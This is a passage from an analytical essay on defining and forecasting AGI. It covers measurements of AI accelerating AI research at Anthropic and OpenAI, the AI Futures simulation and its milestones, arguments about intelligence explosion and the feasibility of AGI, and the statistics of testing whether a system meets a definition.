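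The table shows shares of time, and other measures can mislead. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A researcher who runs several sessions at once can leave most of them idle without delaying the project, so this finding doesn't imply that research would go five times faster without people.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research progress. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the code shipped per contributor at OpenAI has risen several-fold since before 2025, but that the company warns against equating this with research progress. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why the two can differ. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result needs both kinds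 of work in fixed proportion, then even instant coding can only double their output. A team that writes eight times as much code must therefore be doing less of the other work per line, or writing a lot of code that contributes little.

More workers can't remove the delay caused by running experiments. Suppose a 100-day project takes 40 days of thinking and programming and 60 days of waiting for experiments to run. AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate, from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown, that a laboratory with all the most brilliant people in the world but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than laboratories do today.

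One reply is that AI could use the same computing power better. If it chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project in the example would take 30 days, making it 3.3 times faster. A laboratory with many AI workers could also shift to research that needs more thought and fewer chips. This is plausible, but it depends on AI being good at choosing experiments, which is one of the abilities with the least evidence. Some delays would also remain, because an improved training method is useless until somebody trains a model with it.

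### From automated coding to a feedback loop

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, simulates how these effects combine in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group runs the simulation many times with different settings. Only some of the settings come from data, and the group describes the others as intuitive guesses.

The simulation begins with coding, by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. This horizon is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the simulation, AI can do all of a developer's programming once the horizon reaches a required length. The simulation also allows for slower growth in computing power, AI speeding up research along the way, and the trend getting steeper by itself.

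The required task length is a guess. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, the group doubted that any finite length was right. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) preferred to start from how many times faster AI makes programmers. Subtracting one from this number gives the gain, which the simplest version of the method assumes doubles at regular intervals.

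Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that programmers would become replaceable once AI made them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so programmers would become replaceable around May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, the date would be about a year later.

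Once coding is automatic, a laboratory still has to wait for experiments, so the second stage is about research taste, which in the model includes learning from experimental results. How long this stage lasts depends on how much fast coding helps, how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly it improves. In the third stage AI does all the research, and the question is whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

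This doesn't follow from a feedback loop alone. Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling makes AI twice as fast at research. Each new doubling also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, because the easier ideas are gone. The next doubling then takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If this went on, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each doubling made AI only 1.2 times as fast at research, successive doublings would take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, so progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

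No real process doubles infinitely many times. Genewein and colleagues write that frictions typically turn such growth into an S-shaped curve well before that point, and that nobody knows when those frictions will set in for automated AI research. Results from the AI Futures simulation vary accordingly. In some runs, AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people within months, and in others the feedback loop stalls until more computing power arrives.

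The model tracks five milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Is ahead of the developer's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one |
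| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AC and SAR compare AI working alone with people working alone. A company might prefer the AI to its people but get the best results by keeping both, so it could reach either milestone without laying anyone off. The SAR wording in the table dates from November 2026. The group's December 2025 wording was stricter and described a system that makes all human researchers obsolete.

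TED-AI is the closest of the five to AGI, and the group uses it as its definition of AGI when charting its forecasts. The model uses AI's ability to do AI research to estimate when TED-AI will arrive, with a conversion that the group calls very rough. This inference runs in the opposite direction to the argument that AGI can do AI research because it can do every task.

### How much of the research AI does now

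The most direct measure of how much AI research AI does is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any category that Anthropic measured.

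Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias the models have about their own work affects the result. By definition, people still approve the output at AL4, so the 26% doesn't imply that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as those about safety and deployment. Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way, but the same paper reports that the most consequential approvals remain with people.

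They point out that an average can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. If AI leads every task in 26 of 100 equal-sized research projects and none in the rest, those 26 can run at close to machine speed. If it instead leads 26% of the tasks in each project, every project spends most of its time on work that people lead. The index is 26% in both cases, but the bottleneck calculation gives very different speeds.

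OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But The Free Press Journal reports that when agents attempted jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene more than half the time. The two claims are compatible because the milestone doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. Help Net Security reports that agents were still rarely used for high-level planning.

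OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

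Some of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents different tasks. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 70% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If easy tasks made up 20% of the total in March and 60% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 22% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the tasks could also hide improvement, since people tend to give better agents harder work. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same tasks.

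OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports their answers. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. These answers are recollections, and it is often hard to say who had an idea in a long conversation.

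*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since. But the result fits the reports from inside OpenAI that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

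### Whether progress has sped up

AI can do more of the research without speeding it up, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. METR carried out the most thorough measurement, at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers used mainly as an assistant.

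According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, and called that figure very uncertain too. METR also cautioned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison.

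METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered quickly and because being faster at one's own job is different from speeding up the whole company. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier findings that people estimate such effects badly.

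Still, the polls and the index don't necessarily conflict. If AI sped up the work that fills half of research time by a factor of 12 and the rest stayed the same, research overall would go about 1.8 times faster. The one-half share is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how a very large gain for individuals can amount to less than a doubling for the company.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for redaction, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding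 up the research.

Much also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has announced only that it may cross it soon.

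Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks at least doubled in seven months, but the company's own figures show a much smaller change in the pace of improvement on the Epoch index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the index, the best models it tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but this is only a rough indication because the two periods overlap and the two organisations may not be measuring the same models. The doubling on one company's research tasks is therefore weak evidence that the whole field has doubled its pace.

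### What forecasters concluded

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as showing that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches METR's figures, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. The update stresses that speeding up all progress 1.7 times is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If people's work and experiments each took half the time, AI would have to make people's work almost six times faster to speed up overall progress that much.

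| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | AC: median mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AC: median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AC: median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | SAR: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | SAR: likely in 2027; TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

In under a year, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2032 to expecting the automation of all AI research, which is harder, in 2027. The group had moved the other way in 2025, when its new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Forecasts that change this much in response to new data and modelling choices will probably change again.

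The November update uses several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend heavily on data from one company.

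The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the AI Futures simulation and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs (under 4%) had reached an acceleration that large by November 2026. A prediction this poor is a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the model, and discarding the runs that didn't match doesn't fix it. The authors examined several explanations for the miss without reaching strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model predicted slower progress.

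Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody slows development down. The AI Futures group likewise decided in August that its dates would assume development as fast as technically feasible, and the November forecast for SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. These are therefore forecasts of when companies could automate AI research if they tried as hard as they could, and they leave out the chance that a company or government decides to wait.

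## Why a definition does not show that AGI is possible or near

A definition of AGI only specifies what would count as AGI. It implies that if a system is AGI, then it can do certain things, but it doesn't show whether or when anyone could build such a system. The dates in the AI Futures forecasts came instead from measurements of how fast AI is improving and guesses about what it still lacks.

Suppose somebody defines a superliner as an aircraft that flies from London to Sydney in an hour. By that definition, a superliner averages more than 10,000 miles an hour, even if nobody ever builds one or no such aircraft is possible. Likewise, "If machines reach HLMI, they can do AI research" is true by definition, whether or not machines can or ever will reach HLMI.

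### From "if" to "will"

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good based a famous argument on a definition. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and analyses the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

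The definition implies only that the machine could design better ones. To speak of "the first ultraintelligent machine" is to assume that there will be one. The explosion could also fizzle out, as the feedback loop does in some runs of the AI Futures simulation. Chalmers describes a case in which the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people, and each machine designs a more intelligent successor, but the percentage gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. No machine in this series is more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

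A present-day version of the argument might conclude that AI will be doing AI research by 2035. It needs all of these premises:

1. If a system is AGI, it can do AI research.
2. AGI is possible.
3. Somebody will build it.
4. They will do so by 2035.
5. They will promptly use it for AI research.

A suitable definition guarantees the first premise but none of the others. A forecaster might be 95% sure that AGI is possible, give a 30% chance that somebody will build it by 2035 if it is, and be 90% sure that the developer would then use it for research. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 26% chance of reaching the conclusion this way, and none of them comes from the definition.

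A definition strict enough to guarantee research ability, such as HLMI, is also harder to meet by 2035, so changing the definition doesn't help much. People sometimes avoid this trade-off by combining an early date from a forecast about "most" tasks with the research ability implied by a definition that requires "every" task. That argument is invalid because it uses "AGI" in two different senses.

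Chalmers writes that the premise that there will be greater-than-human AI "needs independent support". To get from "can" to "will", Chalmers argues that someone who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. Chalmers therefore adds "absent defeaters" to each conclusion, where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

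### What "could be built" requires

A feasibility definition doesn't require the system to exist. In their survey, Grace and colleagues count an occupation as fully automatable once "machines could be built" to do it. Suppose a laboratory works out in 2031 how to train an air traffic control system in eight months, but regulators forbid its use and nobody trains it until 2040. Air traffic control would still count as fully automatable in 2031. If the same happened in every other occupation, the survey's milestone of full automation of labor would be reached in 2031, while people still did all the work.

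"Could" also has to refer to what people know and have at a particular time. The laws of physics haven't changed since 1900, so if "could be built" meant only that physics allows it, the milestone would have no date, because it would either always have been met or never be met. The survey's questions about single tasks avoid this problem by setting a one-year limit, but the published definition of full automation doesn't repeat that limit, so respondents may have had different limits in mind.

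Even with a time limit, some cases are unclear, such as a laboratory that knows exactly how to build a system but would need ten times as many chips as it can buy. Chalmers mentions limited resources as a case where the line between being unable to use a capacity and never having had it is blurry.

### The brain as an example

The usual reason for thinking AGI possible is that general intelligence already exists, in people. This supports the possibility of an artificial version if human abilities come from the physical workings of the brain. Chalmers sets out the argument as follows:

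1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every organ other than the brain seem to. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that physical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes, and that people are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines.

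Philosophers have attacked all three premises. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, believes the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but these are physical, so engineers might be able to build a device that uses them.

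John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. This objection is important for other purposes, but not for a capability definition, because a machine that does an accountant's work without understanding it still does the work. The remaining objection is that something non-physical affects human behaviour and nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

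Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But human-level intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. If intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the odds still lives on such a planet. Human existence therefore shows that intelligence can evolve, but is much weaker evidence that it evolves easily.

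Together, these arguments make a good case that human-level AI is possible in principle, but they don't show that AI could meet the more demanding definitions. An emulation of one accountant might meet the one-adult standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it couldn't perform surgery, and it wouldn't meet METR's standard, which covers nearly all non-physical work. Emulations of many different people could cover all the office occupations, but they wouldn't count as HLMI if each needed a billion-dollar computer.

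Chalmers's argument that human-level AI will lead to something better also assumes that people will produce AI by a method they can easily improve. This is plausible for machine learning, since developers can nearly always improve a learning algorithm or train for longer. It is less plausible for brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average, although it could get more done on faster hardware.

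The argument is also imprecise about dates. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, which is cautious for writing on this subject but too broad to help anyone decide what to do in the next ten years.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

A program that thinks like a person could exist without anyone being able to find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that finding one by learning from human data is intractable. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so they do not dispute that AGI is possible in principle, but they argue that it is infeasible in practice.

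Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, present or future. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way in other situations. The standard is extremely low. If people might show five of 100 possible behaviours in some situation, a random choice has a 5% chance of being human-like, and the program only has to beat 5% by a small margin. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

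Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set that people might show in *s*, and *n* measures how long a description the situation needs. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

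The proof links this task to a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver can draw as many strings of bits as needed, each labelled 0 or 1, and must tell whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on some of the strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A score clearly above 50% would mean that a perfect program exists, and repeated failure would mean that it almost certainly doesn't. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so Ingenia can't have a fast method.

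A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The puzzle is intractable under an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. For a situation described in only 100 bits, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish the second method.

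Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They also conclude that no one is justified in calling AGI inevitable, because inevitability would require a method that finds AGI in a realistic amount of time.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof is about the wrong data. It concerns learning methods that work on any pattern a computer can efficiently generate, whereas Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every efficiently generated pattern, which computer scientists have known in rough form since the 1980s. It does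 not show whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. It would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but programs learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

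A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, but *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that there isn't even a universal definition of human-like intelligence, since a machine can match people's judgements through entirely different internal processes. The proof could instead identify a part of human behaviour that no method can learn, but that part would have to be more interesting than, for example, the messages people encrypt with a secret key. It would also have to account for methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behaviour, just as the design of the networks that succeeded on ImageNet suits natural images.

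Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the proof as published, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

Even a sound proof of this kind wouldn't rule out AGI under a capability definition, because Ingenia's task is to behave like people, which is different from doing their work well. A chess program that wins every game with moves no human would choose plays well without behaving like a person. A system also doesn't have to learn only from human examples. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could overcome a shortage of good data by training on data they generate through interaction with simulations and the real world.

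### Evidence about dates

Even if AGI is possible, forecasters need other evidence to say when somebody will build it. Grace and colleagues write that there are no established methods for making such judgements well, so people have to combine several noisy ones. Forecasters rely mostly on trends in what AI can do, trends in the inputs to AI development, and the judgement of experts.

A trend in test scores is useful only while it continues. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws, which relate computing power to a model's performance, have predicted improvements very well over limited ranges, but that simple versions sometimes break down.

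Inputs such as computing power are easier to project, but harder to turn into dates for AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, AI advances by one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective computing power, it grows tenfold a year. They consider anything between these two possible. Errors in the estimated growth rate also compound. At tenfold a year, effective computing power grows 100,000-fold in five years, but at fivefold it grows about 3,000-fold and at twentyfold about 3 million-fold.

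AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting, even though they know the technology well. Grace and colleagues asked them how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But so many answered that the change would have made no difference, or would have prevented all progress, that the survey team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

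Chalmers observed in 2010 that the pioneers of one AI method after another had been optimistic and then disappointed, even though their optimism had often not been obviously unreasonable. This record is a reason to allow for later dates than a trend suggests, although it gives little indication of how much later, and recent progress in AI has been much faster than it was then.

### One curve, three thresholds

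The following invented figures show how definitions and evidence together produce a date. They give the share of all tasks that AI can do as well as a professional.

| Year | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 40% | 51% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

Three people could agree about what AI will be able to do in each year and still give different dates for AGI. If one defines AGI as AI that can do most tasks, another as AI that can do 90% of tasks, and the third as AI that can do every task, they might give dates of 2030, 2037 and 2050. A definition sets how capable AI must be to count as AGI, but estimating whether and when AI will become that capable requires evidence.

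Now suppose new measurements show that progress after 2028 will be twice as fast.

| Definition | Original curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 2030 | 2029 |
| 90% of tasks | 2037 | Mid-2032 |
| Every task | 2050 | 2039 |

The new evidence changes every date, even though the definitions stay the same. It also makes the choice of definition less important, because the gap between the first and last dates shrinks from 20 years to 10. If the curve instead levelled off at 95%, AI that can do every task would never arrive, but the dates for the other two definitions might not change.

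Two people can give similar dates for AGI while disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. Someone who expects the original curve and defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of tasks predicts it for 2037, while someone who expects the faster curve and defines it as AI that can do every task predicts 2039. But the first person expects AI to do about 70% of tasks in mid-2032, and the second expects 90%.

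A definition's threshold can also be a price. The machine in the earlier example needs $50,000 of computing for a job that costs $200 in a person's time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, without any change in its abilities, the machine would get below the Forecasting Research Institute's $1,000 limit in just under three years and below the $200 required for HLMI in about four.

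A single curve is a simplification, because definitions that measure something other than professional tasks, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, need their own curves.

### Blurred borders

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with a destination whose borders blur as one approaches. The invented curve illustrates one possible reason. Suppose people who say "most tasks" mean anything from just over half to 90%. On the original curve, this puts AGI somewhere between 2030 and 2037. For a forecaster in 2000, that seven-year range was a small part of the 37 years until the later date, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. In 2029, the definition is just as vague, but the same range makes up seven of the eight years left until the later date.

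Systems that come close to meeting a definition of AGI also raise questions that nobody needed to answer earlier. When no program could do an accountant's job, it made no difference whether AGI had to do it reliably, cheaply or without help. Once a program can do the job correctly four times out of five, at twice an accountant's price and with an hour of human checking, people have to decide which of these requirements the definition includes.

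The concept of AGI is vague but still meaningful. "Tall" has no exact border either, yet a man of two metres is clearly tall. Similarly, a program that only plays chess is clearly not AGI, while a system that does every task better and more cheaply than people clearly is. Forecasts about such clear cases are meaningful, as are claims that one system is closer to AGI than another. The vagueness affects yes-or-no claims about systems near the border and forecasts that name a single year without specifying a threshold.

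People who need a precise definition of AGI can set a threshold. A contract whose terms change when AGI arrives could define it as a system that can do 80% of a listed set of tasks at a stated price and error rate. The 80% would be somewhat arbitrary, like a voting age of 18, but the parties would know what they had agreed to.

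## How to tell whether a system meets a definition

After people agree on a threshold, they still have to find out whether a system reaches it, which is much harder if the threshold is "every task" than if it is "most tasks".

A single failure can refute the claim that a system can do every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. If those failures are genuine, none of the six can do every task.

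A failure is genuine only if the marking is right, the system had the tools and time it needed, and a skilled person could have done the task. A failure that meets these conditions might still be a slip, like those people make. Testers can usually rule out a slip by repeating the task a few times, because a system that normally succeeds nine times out of ten has only a one in a thousand chance of failing three independent attempts in a row.

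### What a clean run of tests shows

Successes can't confirm the claim in the same way, because tests only sample the tasks a system might face. Suppose a system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. A system that couldn't do 1% of the pool would have only a 4.9% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the share of tasks the system can't do is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the upper limit on that share is three divided by the number of tasks tested.

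| Random tasks, with no failures | Upper limit on the share of tasks the system can't do (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit never reaches zero. In an economy with 20,000 kinds of task, even a 1% limit allows for 200 that the system can't do, and those could include everything an AI researcher does.

The result also depends on how testers draw the tasks. If they draw from all the work people did last month, common tasks will dominate the sample. A task that makes up one in 100,000 pieces of work, such as landing an aircraft after an engine failure, has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

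Real tests aren't random samples of human work, because nobody has a complete list of that work to draw from and test makers prefer tasks that are short and easy to mark. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of tasks. If a system solves all 300 coding problems in a random sample, that puts an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate for coding problems of that kind, but no limit on its failure rate for negotiating leases. Long tasks are also expensive to test. To compare a system with people on 300 month-long projects, testers would have to pay for 25 years of skilled work.

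It is easier to confirm that a system can do most tasks. If it passes 285 of 300 tasks drawn at random from a pool, testers can be 95% confident that it can do at least about 92% of the pool, enough to meet a 90% requirement. But the Forecasting Research Institute requires 90% in every office occupation, so testers need a separate sample for each. Even a system that never fails must pass 29 random tasks in an occupation to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 90% threshold there, or 14,500 tasks across 500 occupations.

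### Ten abilities, one score

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities rather than a sample of tasks from the economy. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on how people's test results correlate. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system counts as AGI at 100%. The paper describes the kinds of task a system must solve instead of giving a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Anyone can check by hand whether a system solves them.

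| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

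GPT-5's total of 57% comes from adding up its scores for different abilities. Fourati (2025) objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that this lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. In people, abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. A system that can't store any memories may therefore be much less capable than its total suggests.

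Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, each between 0 and 1, the average with exponent *p* is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

*M*ₚ is the ordinary average at *p* = 1, and low scores count for more as *p* falls. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) replaces it. At *p* = −1, *M*ₚ is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

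Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice of average matters. System A scores 70% on all ten abilities, while system B scores 100% on eight and 5% on the other two.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70% | 81% |
| Geometric mean | 70% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | 70% | 21% |
| Lowest score | 70% | 5% |

If a contract set the AGI threshold at 65%, both systems would qualify by the ordinary average, but only system A would qualify by the others. Which system is better also depends on the average used.

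But Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 100%, and under any of these averages a system can reach 100% only with full marks on all ten abilities. The same systems therefore count as AGI under their definition whether or not one accepts Fourati's objection, which affects only how close the others seem to be.

The 24% isn't a reliable measure of closeness either. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's score would be about 36%. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% of full marks, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but Fourati's measure would rise to about 54%. Two versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and Fourati points out that these results are closer to 24% than to 57%. This is weak support,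 because ARC-AGI-2 tests only a narrow part of what the battery covers.

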